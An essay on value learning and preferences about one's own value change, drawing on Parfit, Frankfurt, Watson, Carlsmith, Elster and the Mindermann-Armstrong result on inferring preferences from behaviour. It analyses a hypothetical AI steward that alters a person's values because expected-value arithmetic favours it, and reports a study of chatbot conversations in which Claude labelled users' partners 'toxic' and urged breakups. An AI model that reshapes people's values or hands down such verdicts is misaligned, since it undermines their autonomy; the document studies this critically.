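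This is the clearest laboratory case of a higher-level preference correcting a lower-level one. It gives some support to Armstrong's 2016 rule, under which meta-preferences always won. But because participants could also give up the principle, a system shouldn't assume in advance which of the two a person will keep. It can show her the conflict and ask, which is a short question and probably disturbs her very little. (People who learn that two of their answers conflict may feel that they ought to make them agree, so the system should make it easy to leave both alone.)

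The method would help less with the preferences that matter most here. People usually break transitivity by oversight and correct it when they notice. Frankfurt's unwilling addict already knows that taking the drug goes against what he wants, so pointing it out would not help him. The experiment also doesn't test change over time. Participants accept the principle and reconsider their choices on the same day, whereas the Russian's principle and his later choice are about twenty years apart.

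### Whether binding oneself shows a wish to be bound

The young Russian's legal document looked like good evidence that he distrusted his later judgement. Economists have often treated the use of commitment devices, which restrict a person's own future choices, as a sign that the person knows about a weakness and wants protection from it. Mariana Carrera and colleagues tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), an experiment with gym members. They offered contracts under which members could lose money for going too rarely but could never earn anything extra. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result.

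Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts for going to the gym *less*. About half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. It's hard to see what wish about one's future self could explain both choices. The researchers concluded that people's decisions partly reflected noise in how they valued the contracts. Accepting a contract had little connection with measures of self-control problems, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of such problems.

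So a system that saw someone sign a commitment could not safely infer that she wanted to bind herself. It might do better to also offer her the opposite commitment, as the experiment did. The Russian would pass this test, because he would not sign a document that forced him to keep the estate. He also gave his reasons and committed himself for one specific purpose. A person who clicks "yes" when an app offers to limit her screen time has done much less to show what she wants.

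### Whose "true self"?

People often describe a welcome change in someone as a discovery of who that person was all along. Wright and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why people think personality is so stable, since they may see an improvement as someone uncovering their true self and not as a change in personality. If people could recognise true selves reliably, an AI could ask them which changes reveal a person and which corrupt them, which would be convenient for value learning.

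George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested how people make these judgements in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). Participants were more likely to think that behaviour reflected someone's true self if they considered it morally good rather than bad. They judged goodness by their own values, so participants with different values could see the true self in different behaviour. This held whether the behaviour came from the person's feelings or beliefs.

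A socialist reading Parfit's story would therefore tend to think that the young man was the Russian's true self and that comfort had corrupted him, while a landowner might think that he became his true self only when he was older. An AI that learned from either reader would learn that reader's politics as if it were a fact about the Russian. The moral graph may have the same weakness, though its participants judged whether fictional characters had become wiser, not whether they had become their true selves.

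Choosing readers with opposing politics would help somewhat. If socialists and landowners agreed that a change was true to the man, their agreement couldn't come from the politics that divide them. It could still come from another value they share but he has never held.

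## Can preferences about change be inferred from what people do and say?

An AI could try to avoid other people's biased views of the Russian's true self by finding the values that best explain everything he ever did and said, but it would need further assumptions to do so. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer a person's preferences, however much of it the AI observes. Their proof is about preferences in general, but it also applies to preferences about value change, because the young man's plea to his wife not to listen to his later self is also behaviour.

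### Planners and reward functions

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person with three objects. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the policy π is what the person would do in every situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. So a correct description of a person is a pair (p, R) for which

p(R) = π

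By watching someone, an AI can at best learn their policy π, meaning what they would do in each situation. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that it learns π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do and gains nothing from watching longer. It then has to infer from π both the person's reward function R and the planner p that turns R into π.

Preferences are difficult to infer from behaviour because every reward function R fits every policy π when paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces π. A man who gives away his land may want to give it away, or he may want to keep every acre but have a planner that makes him give it away regardless of what he wants. Both descriptions fit his behaviour perfectly.

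An AI that picks the wrong description can do a lot of damage. Mindermann and Armstrong measure this damage as regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best possible one. They use an earlier theorem about faulty reward signals to show that if an AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible regret.

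*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why ambiguity about a person's preferences is worse than similar ambiguities in physics. No experiment could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, but this doesn't matter because both give the right predictions. Two descriptions of a person's preferences can also agree on everything she will do, but an AI that tries to give her what she wants will act quite differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter suggested that an AI might decide that a man would rather drink less coffee and drinks it only because he can't wake up otherwise, which seems sensible. In the commenter's second example, the AI decides that people really want heroin, since they seek it out once they have tried it, and that those who never try it are making a mistake.

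### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Physicists reject a theory that adds angels to explain the same observations because the theory without them is simpler. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that the same preference for simple explanations doesn't help an AI find what someone wants. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they give three descriptions that fit any person's behaviour but that nobody would accept.

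| What the person wants | How the planner works |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because every action scores 0 | It produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants |
| To do exactly what she does, because the observed action scores 1 and any other scores 0 | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what she does, because the observed action scores −1 and any other scores 0 | It picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

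If a planner and reward function fit the person's behaviour, a short program can reproduce that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. So no description that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three descriptions in the table consist of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as a fitting description can be.

We also can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite. If a reasonable description says that she wants R and pursues it with planner p, another says that she wants the opposite of R and has a planner that gets everything backwards. For example, a kind woman could also be described as a cruel woman who always fails to be cruel. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, and reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols.

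Mindermann and Armstrong also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the description in which the person wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three descriptions in the table, but it would admit others that split the same trick between planner and reward function.

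They could only conjecture that a reasonable description is more complex than the silly ones. One of their arguments uses anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A reasonable description has to include how strong the bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it varies between people. People also disagree about what is rational. In a 1974 study cited in the paper, Slovic and Tversky found that participants gave different answers to a puzzle about rational choice, and some changed their answers after hearing an argument for the other side. So a reasonable description contains information about both its writer and the person it describes.

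This part of the case is weaker than the rest. A reasonable description may be complex, but so is human behaviour, and the description could still be the shortest way to produce it. One can also write a law of physics that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude that physicists can't find the real laws. If people's minds do contain something like goals and a biased way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain these too. Even then, the mirror image would be nearly as short, and the AI would still have to decide which parts of the program to serve and which to correct.

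### Three accounts of the Russian

The published example closest to the Russian's case is a very simple agent in Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017). It starts by pressing the first of two buttons, and changes buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. This is its whole program, so no facts about it are hidden, but Armstrong still finds three natural accounts of what it wants. It may want to press the first button, with the switch overriding its wishes as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from annoying social obligations. Or it may always do what it wants, with the switch changing which button gives it pleasure.

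If twenty years take the place of the switch, the same accounts apply to the Russian.

| | Lost ideals | Youthful error corrected | No stable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he wants | The peasants to have the land, and to remain a man who wants this | To run his estate well, and to outgrow his illusions | At each age, whatever he approves of then |
| When his judgement fails | In middle age, because of comfort | In youth, because of political fervour | Never |
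| Why he signs the document | He foresees his own decline | He mistakes a phase for his character | It gets him what he wants at twenty-five |
| What his plea to his wife expresses | A lasting wish about his values | The same error as the document | A wish that he later loses |
| Why he asks her to revoke it | Comfort has corrupted him | He has come to his senses | It gets him what he wants at forty-five |

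Parfit assumes that nothing clouds the man's judgement in middle age. This seems to exclude the lost-ideals account, which treats growing comfortable as a way of having one's judgement clouded. But a socialist and a landowner would disagree about whether growing comfortable does cloud judgement.

Part of this extension follows from the one-line proof. In Mindermann and Armstrong's model, a situation can include everything that has happened so far, so a reward function can depend on both who owns the land and whether the man is still a socialist. His policy includes what he says. Any preference about change, paired with a suitable planner, therefore fits any record of what he does and says. Even a record of him resisting the loss of his ideals in every way he can fits a man who longs to lose them but whose planner makes him resist.

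The rest is an argument that no source proves. The one-line proof relies on a planner that nobody would find plausible, while ordinary people might give any of the three accounts in the table to describe someone they know. The Russian's case suggests that a preference about change can remain ambiguous even after an AI has ruled out the implausible descriptions, though it doesn't show that this is true of most people. If someone had dreaded a change all her life, gone through it and then complained bitterly about it, her record would make two of the accounts far-fetched.

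The no-stable-values account reflects a common pattern, though it may look like the least natural of the three. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong lists people's habit of adopting their social group's preferences among the awkward facts about human preferences. If the Russian spent his twenties among radicals and his forties among landowners, he may have picked up both sets of values from his friends. He may have picked up his dread of becoming a landowner from them too, since radicals presumably talk about friends who sold out.

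Asking him whether he really meant his plea may not settle the matter, because at twenty-five he would say yes, but at forty-five he might say that he was showing off. Armstrong's 2017 essay on using people's answers as evidence, *Normative assumptions*, discusses a similar idea, which is to train an AI to ignore lies by giving it a database of statements that people have labelled as true or false. But the labels are also things people say, and if people can mislead about their values, they can mislead about their own honesty. If other people do the labelling, the AI learns their biases instead.

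The ambiguity can even give an AI a reason to change someone. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider an AI that can replace a person's behaviour with behaviour that serves some new reward function. The AI thinks the person's original values are almost certainly the real ones, but it allows a small chance that whatever he pursues after the change is what he really wants in that situation. Here is an example with invented numbers. If a steward leaves the Russian alone, the result scores 10 on either view. If it makes him fond of something very easy to supply, the result scores 9.5 by his old values and 100 by the new ones. With a 99% chance that the old values are the real ones, the expected score of changing him is

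0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4

So the steward changes him, although it is 99% sure he would be worse off. Mindermann and Armstrong say that an AI "overrides" a person's reward function when it puts him in a situation where his behaviour scores badly on that function. Oddly, by this definition an AI also overrides someone if it fails to make him perfectly rational. They admit their model doesn't yet capture ideas like mental integrity or self-determination.

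### What remains uncertain when the planner is known

Most researchers who infer rewards from behaviour avoid the problem by assuming a planner. Recent papers work out what an AI can learn if that assumption is right. A common version is noisy rationality, with the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its total value. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that would produce a given policy under this assumption:

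r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

Here π_t(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s at time t, and s′ is the state that follows. γ is the discount on the future, and ν_t(s) is how good it is, all things considered, to be in state s at time t. The person's behaviour determines only the first term. An AI can choose any values for ν, as long as ν is zero at the end, and the resulting reward function will still predict the same behaviour.

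This is a particular problem for preferences about change, because they are largely about how good it is to be in a certain state, such as still being a socialist at forty-five. Suppose γ is 1 and the young Russian would sign his document with 88% probability. The formula then implies that signing is better than not signing by a total of 2 units, but it doesn't determine where those units come from.

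| How much better it is to be bound than free | How much he enjoys signing | What he is like |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | He wants to be bound |
| 0 | 2 | He likes the gesture and doesn't care about being bound |
| −3 | 5 | He loves the gesture and dreads being bound |

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that richer data of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for a fixed environment, only two kinds of change to a reward function leave the best behaviour unchanged. The first, shown in the table, moves value between an act and its results. The second is any change to the rewards for things that never happen. So if the Russian never lives as a poor man, his behaviour can't reveal what he would think of it.

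One way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that people care only about states, not actions. The lecture note shows that behaviour then determines the reward function up to a constant, if the environment meets a certain condition. This assumption would rule out the possibility that the Russian simply likes signing things. But it would also rule out the religious believer's preference for losing her faith through study rather than a drug, unless the researcher counted her history as part of her state. *Efficient Reward Identification* instead favours reward functions with a simple structure, such as ones that are zero almost everywhere. That may suit a robot with one task, but there is little reason to expect someone's hopes for his own character to have such a structure.

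Researchers can also watch the same person in several environments. Mindermann and Armstrong credit Amin and Singh (2016) with showing that if someone always acts optimally, seeing her in every possible kind of environment removes almost all of this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a less demanding result from 2022, that if the environments differ enough, a learned reward function will carry over to new ones even though it hasn't been fully identified.

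An AI could compare a person's choices across different environments when the choices are ones people make often, such as what to have for lunch. But a person grows old only once, so nobody can watch them do it in a different environment. An AI could learn from many people who each grew old in different circumstances only by assuming that they shared the same values or the same biases.

Another 2026 paper, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, studies situations where one party acts and another responds, much as a person responds to an AI. It aims only to find a reward function that leads to about the same responses as the true one. Even this can be impossible when the only data are responses to a single fixed strategy. The party that acts first would have to vary its behaviour to learn more, and a steward that did so would be experimenting on the man whose values it wanted to learn.

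All of these results depend on assuming the right planner. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), if a person doesn't make decisions the way the researcher assumed, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own. That reward function would look no different from a correct one.

Owain Evans and colleagues made the planner more realistic by including specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferring them together with the person's preferences. This could help with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to abstain in general but gives in each time. It could also detect a Russian who always planned to give the land away next year. But Parfit's Russian no longer plans to give it away at all. To add the fading of ideals to the planner, a researcher would first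 have to decide whether it is a bias, which is what the method was supposed to find out.

### Adding normative assumptions

People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong's normative assumptions serve the same purpose for an AI. His 2017 essay on regret, *Normative assumptions*, defines them as assumptions that distinguish between descriptions of a person that predict the same behaviour. No observation can test such an assumption, so he treats it as part of the definition of what someone wants, not as evidence about it.

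Mindermann and Armstrong hoped that a few simple assumptions, with enough data, would make it possible to infer people's preferences. They didn't identify a set of assumptions that works, and an example from Armstrong suggests why simple ones may be hard to find. A woman randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. If an AI assumes that expressions of regret are accurate, it can conclude that she prefers the sword. But it still can't rule out that she is completely irrational, and that she tried to lie about her preference and failed.

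Seeing more of her decisions helps. If she also tries to get the sword whenever she can, the theory that she is rational about getting things but irrational about describing them becomes needlessly complicated, so a preference for simplicity now counts against it. But people don't always express regret honestly, for example when a formal relative has just given them a present. Armstrong concedes that once the AI has to allow for context, it is again hard to tell values from complicated biases. A commenter added that someone might regret every choice she made, in which case her regret would reveal nothing.

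Regret also has a built-in bias when values change. The older Russian regrets signing the document but not losing his ideals, so an AI that relies on regret will adopt the youthful-error account. It will do so only because regret is about the past, which gives the older self more to regret. If the AI relied instead on people's dread of what they might become, it would adopt the lost-ideals account.

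An AI could treat people's sincere statements about their values as more reliable than their other behaviour. This would rule out the mirror image and the man who wants nothing, because neither matches what the Russian says about himself. But if the AI trusts him equally at every age, it gets the no-stable-values account, since he sincerely says different things at twenty-five and forty-five. To get either of the other accounts, it has to trust him more at one age than another, and this second normative assumption determines which account it infers.

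Armstrong's research agenda gets around the proof by locating preferences in people's mental models, which behaviour doesn't fully reveal. The appendix to the 2018 paper gives an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob bets as if he has that pair, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confident manner. If an AI could read her thinking as a computer program, it would see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. It would still need to know that the part of the program labelled "cards" is about cards.

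The same kind of evidence could show whether the Russian made his plea sincerely or to impress his wife, and whether the older man avoids thinking about the peasants because he is ashamed. But if he is sincere at both twenty-five and forty-five, the AI will find that in his mental model at each age, the values he holds then are better than the alternative. All three accounts are consistent with that, so this assumption lets the AI rule out insincerity but not choose between the two selves.

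**Using the stories people tell.** In his essay on using people's answers, Armstrong asks why everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias. He imagines someone offering less for a product because she has just heard a low random number, because the seller has insulted her in private, or because the seller has insulted her on a live broadcast. He would call the first a bias and the last perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. He thinks this is because people explain themselves with stories about a few important emotions, such as shame, and treat whatever doesn't fit as a quirk. So he suggests that people first teach an AI to recognise the main emotions and stories, and then let it interpret what people say about their values.

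This seems a good way to discard preferences for random numbers. It would help less with the Russian's case, because the idealist who sold out and the hothead who grew up are both familiar stories. Armstrong accepts that people's stories are inconsistent too, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

### Are there actual preferences to find?

If Charlie Steiner is right that people have no "actual preferences" for an AI to discover, the three accounts of the Russian are only three ways of modelling him, and asking which is true is a mistake. Steiner found the idea that there are none counterintuitive but liberating. He thought the task had always been to model people, as well as possible, as they want to be modelled.

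Armstrong, who largely agreed with Steiner, gives reasons for a similar view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He writes that a person's preferences are an interpretation that others choose for some purpose, not a fact about the person. Evolution has given people a strong habit of interpreting each other in similar ways, which makes the interpretation feel like a fact. An AI without this habit could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and Armstrong says it wouldn't be wrong.

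A commenter objected that he really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be mistaken about the world. He compared preferences to temperature. People can represent temperature with many scales, including ones where hotter things get lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong answered that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which is enough for them, but that a generic outside observer wouldn't see any particular set of preferences. The commenter then asked whether this would hold even for an observer who fully understood conscious experience, and the published exchange ends there.

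The commenter's point is convincing for agony, because it is hard to believe that a man who screams in pain secretly enjoys it and is bad at showing it. In the Russian's case, the dispute is about which feelings should count when he is forty-five. Nobody doubts that his feelings were real at both ages, so a complete record of his experiences wouldn't settle it.

Steiner's suggestion gives meta-preferences a large role, because a wish to be modelled in a certain way is a meta-preference. *Goodhart*, an essay from a series on what goes wrong when an AI optimises an imperfect measure, makes a similar proposal. It denies that people have True Values for the AI to miss, and it says it is bad behaviour to model people in ways that go against their meta-preferences. The proposal is circular, since an AI has to model someone before it can know how they want to be modelled, but the essay accepts this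 circularity.

The circularity does little harm if every plausible model of a person gives the same answer. Any plausible model of the Russian would include a wish not to be treated as his mirror image. But his two selves would each want the other to count as mistaken, so the AI's answer on that question depends on which model it started with.

### Evidence that could separate the three accounts

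The proof assumes that the AI already knows what a person would do in every situation. A real AI would know much less, and some of what it didn't know would be relevant to the three accounts. The accounts suggest different reasons for the Russian's change, so we would expect him to behave differently under each one in situations that Parfit doesn't describe.

| Situation | Lost ideals | Youthful error corrected | No stable values |
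|---|---|---|---|
| At twenty-five, he learns what he will know about farming at forty-five | He still signs | He doesn't sign | It depends on his friends |
| At forty-five, he loses his fortune | His socialism returns | He stays as he is | It depends on his new neighbours |
| At forty-five, he keeps his fortune but moves among radicals | Little changes | Little changes | He becomes a socialist again |

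An AI couldn't put one man through all of these tests, but it could study other people whose ideals had faded and who later lost their money or changed friends. It could also try the first test by giving a young idealist good information about what older people in his position have learned. These are ordinary questions about cause and effect, though the answers could be mixed.

Even with clear answers, the AI would need one more assumption. If the man's socialism returned when he lost his money, a landowner could say that poverty had clouded his judgement again. The AI can count the result in favour of the lost-ideals account only if it assumes, roughly, that a change that comes from learning something true is a correction, and a change that lasts only as long as the comfort that caused it is a distortion. This normative assumption is short and many people would accept it, so it is the kind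 that Mindermann and Armstrong hoped to find.

An AI could also get such an assumption from the man himself. It could ask him at twenty-five what would convince him that a later change of mind was an improvement. He might say he would accept the change if he had learned that peasants who were given land ended up hungry, but not if he had merely got used to good dinners. A short question like this would disturb him about as little as one of Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals. When he was forty-five, the AI could check which of these had happened. It could also ask him then what would convince him that his younger self had been right. If he too said that it depended on how the peasants fared, the AI would have a test that both selves accept.

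## What if the preferences about change are themselves mistaken, or were shaped by others?

Even if an AI knew exactly how someone wanted her own values to change, it would still need a reason to follow those wishes. People can want to change for the worse, and they can want it because someone taught them to.

### Why should the higher desire win?

Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict makes the desire to abstain more truly his own by wanting it to win. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked what gives this second-order desire its authority, since it is just another desire and the addict could be as indifferent to it as a wanton is to which of his cravings wins. A third-order desire could support it, but would raise the same question. Frankfurt had tried to end the series by saying that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification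 and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's reply that this only means refusing to consider higher-order desires, which is arbitrary.

Armstrong's preference synthesis stops climbing too, because nothing adjusts the meta-preferences at the top of its fixed order.

Frankfurt answered in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, by comparing the person to someone checking a sum. She could check her addition, then check the checking, and so on forever, but at some point she stops. According to the notes for a philosophy course on MIT OpenCourseWare, she only has to decide that no more checking is warranted, and she can have good reasons for that without believing that another check would find nothing. Similarly, someone can look at his conflicting desires, decide which one he stands behind and stop there. P. S. Greenspan describes wholeheartedness, the state in which no conflict remains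 among a person's higher-order desires, as Frankfurt's way of stopping the regress.

Adrian Piper, an artist and philosopher, objects that nobody can simply decide that no questions remain. If a matter is suspect or half-analysed, a careful observer will keep finding questions to ask about it. Someone who stops asking because he has run out of stamina or interest hasn't given his last desire any authority.

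Frankfurt seems right that it can be reasonable to stop reflecting, and a person who never stopped could never act. But we know what it means to stop checking a sum too early because anyone can find the right answer by adding up the figures again, and nobody can check the Russian's ideals that way. He is also wholehearted both as a socialist and later as a landowner. An AI that treated wholeheartedness as authority would defer most to the people with the fewest doubts.

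Watson's own solution was to drop the levels and distinguish valuing something from merely desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing any good in it. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One sees some value in sex but thinks a celibate life would fulfil him more, so he gives something up. The other thinks his desires are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by abstaining. An AI that followed Watson would look for a compromise between the first man's values, but it would give the second man's desires no weight, however strong they were. Unlike Armstrong's 2019 rule, it would also give the addict's craving no weight. But the second man could be wrong about the devil, and the AI would then ignore his desires entirely because of his mistake.

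### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a boy from a slave-owning town who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Everyone Huck knows has taught him that helping a slave escape is theft. His conscience torments him, and he paddles off to report Jim, but on the way he meets two men hunting for runaways and lies to protect his friend. Afterward he still believes that reporting Jim was right and that he lacked the courage to do it. Later he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, and feels relieved. Then he remembers Jim's kindness and tears up the letter, expecting to go to hell for it.

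The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck can't think of any principle on Jim's side. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who, on Bennett's reading, also felt some pity for his victims but obeyed his principles. Bennett thinks people should keep their principles open to revision in light of their sympathies. He doesn't think feelings should always win, since a mother who gave in to her sick child's fear of the doctor would harm the child.

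In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. While they travel together, Huck comes to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he holds no theory that implies this. He protects Jim because Jim is a person, which is also what makes betraying him wrong. On her account, Huck responds to good reasons that he overlooks in his considered judgement.

This is a problem for any system that favors what people approve of in themselves, because Huck, like the addict, has a desire he disapproves of.

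| | The unwilling addict | Huck |
|---|---|---|
| The desire he acts on | To take the drug | To protect Jim |
| The desire he thinks should win | To abstain | To return Jim to his owner |
| What happens if the AI backs the second desire | He gets off the drug | Jim goes back to slavery |

Suppose Huck's desires have the same weights as the addict's did earlier. Under the 2019 rule, the addict's craving and Huck's sympathy both prevail, which is bad for the addict and good for Jim. If the weight of the meta-preference rises from 30 to 50, the craving and the sympathy are both outweighed, so the addict gets help but Jim ends up enslaved. No single set of weights gets both cases right. An AI that knew only the levels and strengths of these desires would have to treat the addict and Huck alike.

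Huck's sympathy grew as he found out what Jim was like, whereas the addict's craving doesn't depend on learning anything. An AI could use this difference if it assumed, as seemed promising for the Russian, that a change that comes from learning something true is a correction. That assumption would be a better guide than Huck's own verdict on himself. But somebody has to decide what counts as learning. A slaveholder would say that Huck had learned nothing and had grown fond of bad company, and an AI whose designers agreed would record his sympathy as the distortion.

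### Is there a better Huck to ask?

One reply is that the AI should ignore what Huck wants for himself now and ask what he would want if he knew more and thought harder. Franklin and colleagues objected that somebody has to choose the ideal conditions. Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues more generally, in *On the limits of idealized values*, that no procedure for idealising a person is privileged over the others.

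Carlsmith begins with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote its goal in one place, so they could make it cleverer and better informed and check that the goal stayed the same. In people, by contrast, desires, principles and habits of thought are tangled together. Idealising them is meant to make them coherent, so there is no earlier, definite set of values to check the result against. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the idealising procedure.

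If we choose the standard for judging someone's preferences without consulting them, the usual candidate is what they would want with full information. But a being that knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal, except that it is a bit like happiness, and it insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong. The order in which someone learned the facts might also change what they ended up wanting. And if knowing some of the facts can't settle what a person should want, knowing all of them won't either.

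Using the procedure the person endorses now gives final authority to her present views about how to reflect. Those views may conflict, and this approach doesn't allow for the possibility that they are wrong. Some people would endorse a procedure that locked in their errors before they had learned much. Huck Finn, for example, might well choose more Sunday school, which would reinforce his belief that helping Jim escape is wrong.

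Using the procedure a person would endorse once idealised is circular. That standard is also too easy to satisfy, because anyone who could brainwash her could also make her approve of the brainwashing.

A version of Watson's regress arises here. Carlsmith finds that, for any procedure, he can imagine another to check it. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would settle a question, he wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

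The best answer is that the procedures may agree on a lot even if none is privileged. Carlsmith doubts that many plausible idealised versions of himself would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly all of them reject something, he has a good reason to call it a mistake without settling which one is the true ideal. This helps with Huck, since most procedures that let him hear from people who had been slaves would probably turn him against slavery, although plenty of educated slaveholders heard such accounts and didn't change their views. It helps less with the Russian, because the procedures could easily disagree about his case.

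Agreement among idealised selves also matters more to some people than to others. Lukas Gloor, commenting on the essay, pointed out that someone unsure of her values mostly stands to gain from deferring to reflection, but someone with firm convictions could lose what she thinks is worth fighting for. The young Russian has firm convictions and would surely refuse to defer.

Carlsmith ends up treating the idealised selves as advisers. A person can listen to them, but she has to choose which to follow, and in choosing she partly creates her values instead of discovering them. That is a reasonable way for someone to live, but it leaves an AI acting for her with little to do except show her where several kinds of reflection might lead and let her pick. The result then depends a lot on how the AI describes those possibilities.

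### Preferences that fit the circumstances

Huck's conscience came from the society around him. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined a subtler way that circumstances shape what people want. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what is within her reach, though both can lead to the same preferences.

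Elster also suggests that adaptive preferences can be recognised by their tendency to reverse when the options change. If someone prefers the country while she is stuck there and the city once she has moved, she has probably adapted both times. But if she has tried both and settled on one, she has learned from experience, and moving her again won't reverse her preference.

Meta-preferences can adapt to circumstances in the same way. A woman who grows up in a town where women don't have careers may stop wanting one, and she may also come to think that ambition is unattractive and hope never to feel it. If an AI asks her how she wants to change, she will sincerely say that she wants to be more content. Any ambition she felt would then count as drift. Elster's sign might reveal that she had adapted, but only if she got a real opportunity to work and enough time to take it seriously. Her meta-preference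 gives her a reason to turn that opportunity down.

The Russian's ideals are a little like the fox's opinion of the grapes, because he despised estates before he had one and changed his mind once he did. The comparison is imperfect, since he knew he would inherit, while the fox could not reach the grapes. A critic could say that his socialism was adaptive, but a socialist could say the same of his later contentment, since it adapted him to being rich.

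But adaptation isn't always a reason to discount a preference. A runner who loses the use of his legs may gradually come to love chess. He never decided to, and he might go back to running if he could, but few people would want an AI to treat his love of chess as a distortion. All meta-preferences, including good ones, have causes that people didn't choose, so an AI that rejected preferences for that reason would have nothing left to learn from. Huck got his conscience from the same kind of upbringing that teaches other children not to be cruel, so even a complete history of how he got it wouldn't show what was wrong with it.

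### When the approval changes too

Someone who deliberately influences another person can change both that person's values and their opinion of the change. In an example from another set of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a hypnotist implants a second-order desire in someone, who then brings his other desires into line with it. By Frankfurt's original standard he has the will he wants, and he is sincere when he says he is glad of the change. Requiring a third-order desire doesn't help, because the hypnotist could implant that too.

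Conversations with chatbots now give some evidence of how people's values are influenced outside thought experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a user handing her moral judgements over to the chatbot. Claude models classified the conversations, which kept the conversations private, and in a validation test more than 95% of the models' ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

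Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In the worst conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. The users had nearly always asked for the verdict and seldom pushed back.

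Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when the conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs, but it was well below average when they showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values.

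The evidence that people liked such conversations at the time and regretted them later is thin. Nobody asked these users for a second rating after a few weeks, so the researchers could detect regret only if someone voiced it in the same conversation, as some people did after sending romantic messages that Claude had written ("it wasn't me"). The researchers also used regret as one of the signs of actions and judgements that went against a person's values, so low ratings in those cases follow almost by definition.

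The same limitation affects the most relevant result. In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% (about 720) and of actions against the person's values in 0.018% (about 270). They found no value judgements that had clearly departed from the person's own values, but they warn that this doesn't mean there were none. An outsider can recognise a false belief that the police are following someone even if that person never doubts it, and most of the users with distorted beliefs never did. There is no such outside check for a changed value, so the method could detect one only if some of the user's old disapproval survived. It would miss the cases in which the value and the approval had changed together.

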